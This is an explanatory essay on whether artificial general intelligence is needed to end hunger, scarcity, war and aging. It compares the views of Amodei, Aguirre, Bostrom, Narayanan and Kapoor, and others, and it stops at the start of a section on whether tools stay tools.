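# Do we need artificial general intelligence to end hunger, scarcity, war and aging?

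## What it means to need AGI for a problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers and company leaders expect such a system to end, or help to end, hunger, material scarcity, war and aging. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, guesses that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. By contrast, Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a longer essay against building AGI, holds that more limited AI "can yield (almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". The two positions overlap more than these statements suggest, and part of the disagreement comes from the word "need", which people use in at least three senses.

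### The kinds of AI in dispute

Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Amodei dislikes the term and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer (including ordering materials and directing laboratory work), and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks, repeats the definition. This standard is much higher than "as well as skilled humans" and close to superintelligence, which means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. A forecast about powerful AI therefore may not hold for a system that only just qualifies as AGI.

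Keep The Future Human treats AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. Tool AI is AI that its makers keep limited in at least one of these respects so that humans stay in control of it. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but does only one task, with modest skill. A small language model covers many topics with little skill. AlphaGo plays the board game Go very well but can do nothing else, so it is narrow AI (AI for one kind of task) as well as tool AI. The most important example for medicine is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize.

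Tool AI is a much broader category than narrow AI. Keep The Future Human counts clever general systems that answer questions but take no action as tool AI, and even human-level general systems, provided that people make the key decisions. Many others would call a human-level general system AGI. So one camp could call a system a tool while the other called the same system AGI, and their disagreement would be about how much authority it has.

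### Three senses of need

A problem strictly needs AGI if nobody could ever solve it without AGI. Someone who thinks that human scientists with narrow tools could never untangle the biology of aging is claiming a strict need. Such claims are very hard to establish, as a recent case from mathematics illustrates. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, went unproved for 167 years until a mathematician produced a proof with an AI model in November 2026. A rival human proof surfaced on the day of the announcement, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the rival proof holds, advanced AI was never strictly needed. The question stays open if it fails, because a long run of failure shows only that a problem is difficult, not that people could never solve it.

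A practical need is weaker. People need AGI in this sense if they could solve the problem without it but will not do so within a stated time, because they will not do what it takes. For example, someone might accept that the world could feed everyone with present knowledge and still predict that governments will not arrange it by 2050. This claim includes a date and a forecast of how people will act, and studies of crop yields cannot confirm that forecast.

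Acceleration is a still weaker kind of need, in which the problem gets solved either way but AGI solves it sooner. Amodei puts most cancer in this class. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for some decades, and he concludes that human science is on track to eliminate most of it this century. (At a steady 2% a year, a little over a fifth of the current death rate would remain in 2100, so "most" is fair but "eliminate" is too strong.) Keep The Future Human, on the opposite side of the debate, also concedes that cures will take longer without AGI and that the delay is a real loss. On disease, at least, the two sides mainly disagree about how to weigh the delay against the risk.

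A problem can need AGI in any of these senses without AGI being enough to solve it. Amodei distinguishes developing a cure from ridding the world of the disease, since someone still has to pay for the treatment, deliver it and persuade wary people to take it. AGI could also be sufficient for a problem that doesn't need it. Health workers wiped out smallpox in the 1970s without AI, though an AGI could presumably have planned that campaign too. People can easily mistake "AGI will solve this", which is a claim about sufficiency, for a claim that AGI is needed.

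### Returns to intelligence

Whether AGI would help with a problem depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better people or machines do a task when more or better thinking goes into it. Amodei adapts the idea from economics, where the value of one more worker depends on what the workers have to work with. Once an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little because planes are the bottleneck, the factor that limits progress. Similarly, AGI would add an enormous supply of intelligence, but this would do little for a problem where something else is the bottleneck.

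Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking, design and analysis and six years of waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years. In general, if a share *p* of a project's time goes on work that intelligence can speed up, and that work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* grows, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), which is about 1.7 in this example. Intelligence can exceed that limit only by shortening the waiting too, for instance by choosing drugs so well that fewer trials fail.

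Amodei thinks more good minds could speed up discovery in biology. He gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. He thinks they lacked only the idea, and that more good minds would have found it sooner. But this example is chosen in hindsight, and it leaves out equally clever ideas that failed in the lab.

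He lists five factors that can hold intelligence back.

The speed of the outside world limits anything that has to happen in sequence. Cells take time to divide, and a study of long-term outcomes in humans can take decades, no matter who designs it. Lack of data is another limit. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

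Intrinsic complexity covers systems that are hard to predict. When three bodies pull on one another by gravity, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could generally predict their motion only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Constraints from humans include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples are nuclear power and supersonic flight, which work technically but which he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back. The last factor, physical laws, is the only absolute one. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

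The other four can loosen with time. Intelligence might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help to reform the trial system. People disagree about how far this can go. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the essay asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks would remain unavoidable, given far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments tenfold. Amodei had anticipated the objection in a footnote, where he argued that AI will probably build better AI, but that each further gain in intelligence will achieve less as the other factors take over. Neither side offers measurements. The commenters' case seems stronger for slow experiments and missing data, where ingenuity can find a substitute. It seems weaker for human constraints,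 because a government that starves a rebel province, for example, usually does so deliberately.

### What would count as solved

Each of the four problems has a modest target and an ambitious one, and people often argue about AGI without saying which they mean.

| Problem | Modest target | Ambitious target |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | No famine | No undernourishment: nobody habitually gets too few calories for an active, healthy life |
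| Material scarcity | Basic needs met for everyone | Post-scarcity: everyone can have the goods they want with little or no human labour |
| War | Fewer wars | No wars |
| Aging | Longer healthspan, the years a person lives in good health | Aging halted, so that the chance of dying within a given year stops rising with age |

Whether ending scarcity requires AGI depends on whether the target is closing the income gap between countries or reaching post-scarcity. Amodei gives income per head as about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Closing that gap requires no undiscovered technology, because Americans already live at the higher level. Several East Asian economies grew at about 10% a year under human planners, and at that rate, leaving population growth aside, $2,000 becomes $75,000 in 38 years. At 20%, Amodei's "dream scenario" for growth with AI, it takes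 20 years, so AI would accelerate the catch-up. Post-scarcity would require machines that do almost all the work, and it is hard to see how they could fall far short of AGI. Even then, no technology could give everybody positional goods, such as rank or the best address in town, because their value depends on others having less of them.

Goals for aging also range from modest to ambitious. Better treatment of heart disease or diabetes adds healthy years by methods that medicine already uses. Halting aging is a far larger change. If a person's chance of dying stayed at one in a thousand every year, they would live another thousand years on average. Amodei's target, a lifespan of 150, lies between the two. More ambitious goals make a stronger case that AGI is strictly needed, but they also raise more doubt about whether human biology permits the result at all.

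Hunger includes both famine, which relief can stop if it gets through, and undernourishment that persists in households that are poor year after year. For war, the ambitious target requires every government and armed group to keep the peace indefinitely. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace in the way he expects it to favour health, so whether AGI would be enough to end war is a harder question than whether it is needed.

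### Existing tools and the state of AI in late 2026

What counts as an existing tool changes over time. In 2015 no existing tool could reliably predict protein structures, but by 2026 AlphaFold was in ordinary use. *Keep The Future Human* judged Tool AI manageable as long as it stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the day, and those systems have since changed a great deal. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, apparently a large advance on a model only two weeks older. As tools improve, the claim that existing tools are enough becomes easier to defend, but it also gets closer to the claim that AGI will do the job. The claim about existing tools is only definite if it gives a date or a level of capability.

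The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most striking evidence of what the strongest systems could do by the end of 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. By 25 November another team at Anthropic, again using the company's AI model Claude, had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and mathematicians at Waterloo and MIT ran their own successful checks, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

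Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises Alpöge's own account of who did what. By that account, he chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and found a substitute for a technique that would not carry over. Claude then supplied the crucial steps, some of them in areas where he is not yet expert. A person therefore set the direction, which matters to anyone who counts autonomy as part of AGI. Amodei's limiting factors also constrain mathematics less than any other field. A proof needs no animals, harvest or government consent, so this success shows what intelligence can achieve when almost nothing else limits it.

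Other claims concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Because changing the surrounding software affected the score so much, either figure is a poor basis for declaring that a system has reached AGI. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of the term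 has shifted since it spread beyond the technical literature.

El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that after the Riemann proof Elon Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived, though he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange and adds that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold. If AGI means intellectual work alone, LeCun's examples do not strictly count against it, but they matter a good deal in farming, building and laboratory work, where a system that can only think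 needs a person or machine to do the physical work.

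## The case that these problems need AGI

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what AGI might do about disease, poverty and war. His central forecast is that biology would make a century of progress in a few years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He presents this as a guess about what could happen if everything goes right, and he admits that he has no rigorous method behind it. Other writers argue for AGI by pointing to the number of people who die while the world waits for it, or because they fear that research will slow almost to a halt if only humans do it.

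### What Amodei expects, and how sure he is

His boldest forecasts are for health. If AI advances quickly, he thinks that within 7 to 12 years of the essay, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. People might live to 150. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

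In all of these cases, AI would speed up progress that people would eventually make anyway. Amodei says this explicitly about mental illness, most of which he thinks research was on track to cure or prevent within a hundred years without AI. In a footnote he takes nearly the same view of lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and he thinks human science would probably find some way to continue the trend. This seems too optimistic. As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and a country where few children die cannot repeat it. Continuing the trend there would mean adding decades to old age, which medicine has never done in humans. Someone who doubts that scientists could do this without AI has a stronger reason to want AGI than Amodei gives.

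He is less confident about poverty. He thinks intelligence helps more directly with inventing things than with running an economy, which depends on the choices of millions of people, and that corruption and poverty make each other worse. The 20% yearly growth in poor countries is a goal, and he does not expect it to happen by default. Half of it would come from better economic decisions, perhaps by "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from technology that spreads through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. He expects this growth to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, against roughly $13,000 in China, so it would take closer to ten years, and population growth would slow the rise per person. For hunger, he hopes for a second Green Revolution that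 raises crop yields as greatly as the first did in the twentieth century. He also guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, because every side in a conflict can use it, and he worries that it will strengthen propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that a coalition of democracies will get powerful AI first, use it to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that join. Peace would then depend on who had the AI and how wisely they used it. Even so, he calls the triumph of liberal democracy and political stability "perhaps not even likely". He never claims that ending war needs AGI, and part of the coalition's purpose is to protect democracies from a danger that AGI itself would create if an authoritarian government got it first.

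### What his 2026 essays change

Amodei stood by the promises in his 2026 essays but attached more conditions to them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks of AI. He also argued that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable.

In June, Amodei discussed what could hold back AI's benefits in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He expects AI to produce many more candidates, including some for diseases nobody has ever treated successfully, and warns that they will overload the system unless it is reformed. He wants regulators to start setting standards now for accepting new kinds of evidence, such as computer predictions of drug toxicity. He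 also suspects that powerful AI will make economic growth easy and that sharing it will be the hard part. In both cases, he thinks AGI would not be enough without government action.

The same essay makes AGI look more dangerous to peace. It predicts that powerful AI will become the main source of military power, so a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

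By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases, now "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI, so the forecast has become more definite. Delay also matters to him personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Yet he thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and he accepts that some patients will wait longer for cures as a result.

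Other heads of AI companies have made equally large promises in less detail. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. Both predictions leave open whether people could achieve these things without AI. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman and Hassabis both backed Amodei's proposal to slow down. All three men run AI companies, and Amodei warned in 2024 that companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists.

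### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he points out that the rest of us will die within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but refusing it is also dangerous.

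Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He also thinks it could help governments avoid war by advising them on the consequences of their decisions and helping them coordinate. But advice prevents a war only if the leaders involved want to avoid one and believe the adviser, and Bostrom does not explain why they would.

Taken literally, Bostrom's slogan makes AGI strictly necessary for escaping death from aging, but elsewhere in the paper he concedes that effective anti-aging treatments could come from AI short of AGI, or from medical research without AI. He finds this more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. With such treatments in sight, people could wait much longer for AGI to become safe. On his reading, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The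 dispute is therefore largely about timing, and Bostrom's claim is that AGI is needed in practice, within the lifetimes of people now living. That deadline matters so much because he adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, and all his calculations of how much risk is worth taking depend on that view.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay on the costs of caution. She was responding to a man on Twitter who had asked supporters of a moratorium on AI development to think of the terminally ill, who might not live to see it end. Five million families a year bury a child under five, and hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty. Science and economic growth could help nearly all of them, but only tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on such problems.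 AI that could do everything they do might supply hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, each better than the best human. Piper argued that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should therefore think there was a good chance of one within years of such AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living much longer. She still wanted AI development to slow down, because she judged the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high.

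One reader objected that researchers are often not the bottleneck. Scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and most of the remaining time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another reader replied that this hardly affects the conclusion, because if AGI arrived in 2035 and the trials took five years, a cure that was due in 2200 would still arrive in 2040. The arithmetic is right, but the reply assumes that a shortage of thinking accounts for nearly all of the wait until 2200, and that long studies in patients account for little of it.

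Even if AGI would only speed up research on aging, a person in their nineties would need it, because they will not live long enough to benefit from slower progress. If a treatment arrives in 2040 with AGI and in 2090 without it, humanity gets it either way, but most people who are over 40 today get it only with AGI. This makes delay a serious argument for AGI, even though it assumes little about what science can eventually do. However, the same argument equally supports any other way of saving people sooner. For example, a food convoy now would help a child who will otherwise starve this year, while AGI in 2035 would come too late.

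### The stagnation argument

Amodei and Piper both take it for granted that human science would get there in the end. A further argument, which draws on the economics of growth, challenges that assumption. It runs as follows:

1. Lasting growth in living standards comes from new ideas, such as better seeds, drugs and machines.
2. Each further gain takes more research than the one before.
3. People do the research, so the number of researchers cannot keep growing forever unless the population does.
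4. Birth rates are falling, and the world's population will eventually shrink.
5. Progress will therefore slow towards a halt, unless machines take over the research.

The main evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers in each. The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in progress per researcher in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double about every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

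A short equation shows how this leads to stagnation. Let *A* be the stock of useful knowledge, measured by the output per person that it makes possible, and let *S* be the number of researchers. Knowledge then grows at the rate

*g* = *c* × *S* / *A*ᵝ

where *c* is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing at the same rate forever. With β above zero, the growing stock of knowledge drags the rate down, and growth stays steady only if *S* rises as fast as *A*ᵝ. In that case *g* = *n*/β, where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With β at 3, which is close to the paper's estimate for the whole American economy, growth of 1% a year requires 3% more researchers every year.

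If the number of researchers stops growing, progress continues but slows. Growth that starts at 1% a year falls to 0.25% after a century. If the number shrinks, total knowledge approaches a ceiling, which is about 1.6 times its present level if researchers decline by 1% a year. Jones (2022) described this outcome in *The End of Economic Growth?*, where living standards stagnate while the population gradually dies out. Machines change this because they can count towards *S*, and companies can build more of them much faster than people can raise and train scientists.

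The mathematics is sound, but the premises about people are open to question. Only a small share of humanity works in research, and many talented people in poor countries never get the chance. Better schools and more research jobs could therefore keep the number of researchers rising for decades after the population peaks. The United Nations' 2024 projections put that peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion people. Birth rates could also recover, though few countries that have tried to raise them have had much success. The estimate of β is uncertain too. It treats all research effort alike, so if scientists now spend more of their time on paperwork or on duplicating one another's work, ideas will look harder to find than they are.

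Narrower AI could also help by raising *c*, the amount each researcher achieves, but a single improvement does not remove the ceiling. In the example with shrinking research, doubling *c* lifts the ceiling only from 1.6 to about 1.9 times present knowledge. Human researchers would need tools that kept improving fast enough to offset both the falling number of researchers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Much of the argument depends on whether tools short of AGI could do this, which is uncertain.

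A more serious weakness is that the argument is about new knowledge, while hunger and basic poverty depend largely on how existing knowledge spreads. The argument matters more for post-scarcity and halting aging, which do require discoveries. Even there, we cannot determine from the equation whether those discoveries lie above or below the ceiling.

### Would a world without AGI stand still?

Some participants in online AI forums are more pessimistic than any of these authors. One predicts that if governments ban AGI, the next 60 to 100 years will be like the last 60, with more regulation and an older population, and gives odds of 999 to 1 that the person they are answering will not outlive that period. The commenter thinks human-level AI could solve nearly everything outside medicine, mainly by controlling robots that manufacture goods and construct buildings, but that medicine would need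 superintelligence, so banning it amounts to choosing death. They argue that the body has thousands of interacting variables, too many for a doctor to master in a lifetime, and that an old body is so unstable that a small disturbance can kill it. Keeping someone alive past a certain age might therefore take an implant that monitors them around the clock and releases drugs, some of them newly invented for that patient.

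This comes close to a claim of strict need, but the commenter also allows that people might extend lifespans gradually without superintelligence, over perhaps ten generations of trial and error. That makes it a practical need for anyone alive now. The commenter's forecast also assumes, for the sake of argument, that governments would ban even existing AI before anyone made much use of it. Supporters of Tool AI don't want such a ban. The recent past is also a poor example of stagnation, since deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half, as Amodei points out. And no single doctor has to understand the whole body, because medicine already divides that work among specialists and computers.

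Readers of Piper's essay discussed other routes. One proposed slowing only general systems while continuing to develop specialised AI for medicine. Another replied that specialised systems can also be dangerous, because an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilisation. A third proposed stopping AGI and using drugs or other biotechnology to make people more intelligent, but admitted that this would take much longer. None of them estimated how long these routes would take, so although they identified alternatives, they didn't show that anyone now alive would benefit.

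### How few of the claims are strict

| Claim | Holder | Sense of need |
|---|---|---|
| AI cures most disease within 5 to 10 years | Amodei | Acceleration, since he expects human science to do much of it this century |
| People live to 150 | Amodei | Acceleration, though with less support than for disease |
| Poor countries grow by 20% a year | Amodei | Acceleration of a process that some countries have already completed |
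| AI brings peace | Amodei | No claim of need |
| A cure for cancer comes long before 2200 | Piper | Acceleration |
| People now alive escape death from aging | Bostrom | Practical need, unless a medical breakthrough comes first |
| Only superintelligence can manage an aging body | Forum commenter | Practical need for anyone now alive |
| Living standards keep rising without limit | The stagnation argument | Strict need, if every premise holds and lesser tools cannot keep up |

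Only the stagnation argument implies that AGI is strictly necessary, and it does so for a goal far beyond feeding everyone or ending extreme poverty. Most advocates don't need to claim this much. If AGI would bring a cure forward by fifty years, that is reason enough to want it, even if people could eventually find the cure without it. But an argument based on speed has to compare AGI with the fastest alternative that people could realistically pursue, and these writers mostly compare it with science continuing at its present pace.

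## The case that they can be solved without it

People who think the world can end hunger, scarcity, war and aging without AGI usually hold one of two views, and they often shift between them. The first is that the world already knows enough but lacks distribution, incentives and public investment. Someone who blames famine on armies that block food, for example, will expect little from AI of any kind. The second view is that more intelligence would help a great deal, but that tool AI can supply it. A person who wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease may expect a lot from better software and see no reason for it to be AGI.

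### When intelligence is not what is missing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect even very capable AI to take decades to change the world. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. After researchers invent a better method, companies have to build products with it, people have to decide to use them, and whole industries may have to reorganise. A breakthrough in AI directly speeds up only the first step, invention.

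Their main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. Early figures for generative AI fit this pattern. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but that doesn't mean employers have reorganised work around it.

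*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025 by the same two researchers, adds that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them quick. The bottlenecks tend to be regulations or institutions that nobody has managed to reform. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay in upgrading it.

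Slow adoption is a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid change, but it doesn't show that people will solve these problems without AGI. If a farm ministry needs twenty years to get a better seed to farmers, AGI will struggle to end hunger quickly, and so will everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue against building more capable AI, which they expect to keep improving indefinitely. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so it has little bearing on war.

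One objection is that AGI might avoid much of the delay, because a system that could do a whole job might join an office as a new employee does, without anyone redesigning the office. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so an AI would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. But human recruits have to do this too, and usually manage it in months.

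A participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, growing evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help, but they still expected slow effects on jobs. American unemployment was then below 5% and growth was average, which is consistent with their view, but figures from one spring are not enough to tell a delay of five years from one of forty. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to build better AI by itself.

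In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object that AGI's supporters expect it to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Institutions cause delays, but they also do work that a faster system would still need. For example, a drug regulator that delays a cure also keeps unsafe drugs off the market.

In 2023, a contributor to an online AI forum listed projects that don't depend on AGI, including cheap solar and nuclear energy, genetic engineering, taxes on land values, new cities with their own rules, and more automation with existing AI. The author did not claim that such a future was likely, called some of the ideas speculative, and later said that a good future would eventually need AGI. The author wanted to show that people had things worth working on in the meantime.

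Readers attacked most of the items as unworkable or unimportant. The author replied that many of these readers seemed to reserve their optimism for AGI, although building it safely might be at least as hard as anything on the list. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks governments are too incompetent to approve nuclear power stations but expects them to manage AGI well. It doesn't make the listed projects easier, though. For example, the author thought a working civilisation should be able to deal with climate change without AGI, since nuclear power has been a mature technology for decades. A reader answered that about a quarter of emissions come from sources other than energy, and that forecasts already rely on carbon capture methods that engineers have yet to develop. Both could be right, because political will could deal with one part of the problem while another part still needs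 new technology.

### Aguirre's proposal for tool AI

Keep The Future Human, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes supplying the missing inventions without AGI. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. His proposal treats AI systems differently depending on how they combine autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems strong in only one of these, and would allow systems strong in two with much more supervision. For example, an AI that has mastered every science but only answers questions is general and capable but not autonomous, while a self-driving car is autonomous and capable but can only drive. He would forbid systems strong in all three, and would limit the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody builds superintelligence.

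If a permitted system acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee that it will stay within set limits, meaning a figure for how likely it is to fail and a good reason to believe that figure. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the program off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre thinks AI-powered proof software could extend this method to much more complex programs, even AI itself. However, someone would still have to define "humans stay in control" precisely enough for a computer to check, which may be harder than the proof.

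Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. People have barely begun to use existing AI, and many of the systems that outperform humans at scientific prediction are narrow and need far less computing power than AGI would. He adds that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who need better tools more than they need replacements.

The earlier example of a drug that takes ten years, four of thinking and six of waiting for results, gives a rough idea of how much "surprisingly little" might be. If tools make human researchers three times as fast, the thinking takes 16 months and the drug is ready after about seven years and four months. If AGI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the drug takes just over six years. The tools therefore save about two-thirds as much time as AGI would. But if a cure for aging needs ten such projects in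 sequence, AGI finishes about 13 years sooner than researchers with tools, and many people would die in those years. AGI could also run far more projects side by side, although they would compete for the same laboratories and patients. Aguirre concedes the delay but considers it worth accepting because people can wait until AGI is safe.

The novelist Karl von Wendt, in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023), reaches a similar position from a more pessimistic starting point. He suspects nobody can ever prove that a self-improving AGI will share human values. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, but thought six months far too short. He wants developers to build powerful narrow AI instead of general intelligence.

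One reader supported von Wendt with an analogy from biology. Nearly all of the human body's more than 30 trillion cells are specialised. The body keeps only a small reserve of stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of cell but are especially prone to cancer. The analogy also partly weakens von Wendt's case, because specialised blood cells come from stem cells, and a body without stem cells would soon die. Similarly, someone or something has to build narrow tools. At present, teams of experts spend years building each one, and an AGI could presumably build them much faster.

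Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed a general system that might fill this gap without acting on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own that would develop theories to explain data and attach probabilities to its answers. Researchers could ask it which hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease best fits the evidence, then run the experiments themselves. In Aguirre's terms, it would be general and highly capable but not autonomous. No one yet knows whether such a system can be built, or whether it would keep up with AI that runs its own experiments.

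### What narrow systems have sped up

AlphaFold is the best-known evidence for narrow AI. Taipei Times (2025) puts it in the same class as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Over several decades, scientists had worked out the shapes of about 150,000 proteins. AlphaFold then predicted about 200 million in roughly a year, according to MacSparky's *Specific vs. General Artificial Intelligence*, a blogger's summary of an interview with Hassabis. Some of these predictions are much less reliable than others, although the blogger calls the proteins "solved". Still, biologists can now look up in minutes a shape that might have taken months or years to find in the laboratory.

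AlphaFold's designers trained it on protein structures that other scientists had already measured, and few problems in biology have so much good data. Knowing a protein's shape is also just an early step towards a drug. Chemists still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein, and doctors have to test it in patients. If finding the shape used to take one year of a ten-year project, AlphaFold can shorten the project by at most that year.

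Narrow AI has also helped to find antibiotics. For *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT tested about 2,300 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing compounds. When the researchers tested the most promising ones, they found halicin, which killed several drug-resistant bacteria and treated infections in mice. AI made the search much faster, but it didn't make antibiotics more profitable. New antibiotics sell badly because doctors keep them in reserve to prevent resistance. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Without AGI, governments could use public money to pay companies to keep such drugs available, however few they sell.

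Some narrow systems don't speed anything up. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In testing, it could therefore draw on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Either a more intelligent system or a more careful trial might have caught the mistake.

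### Will tools stay tools?

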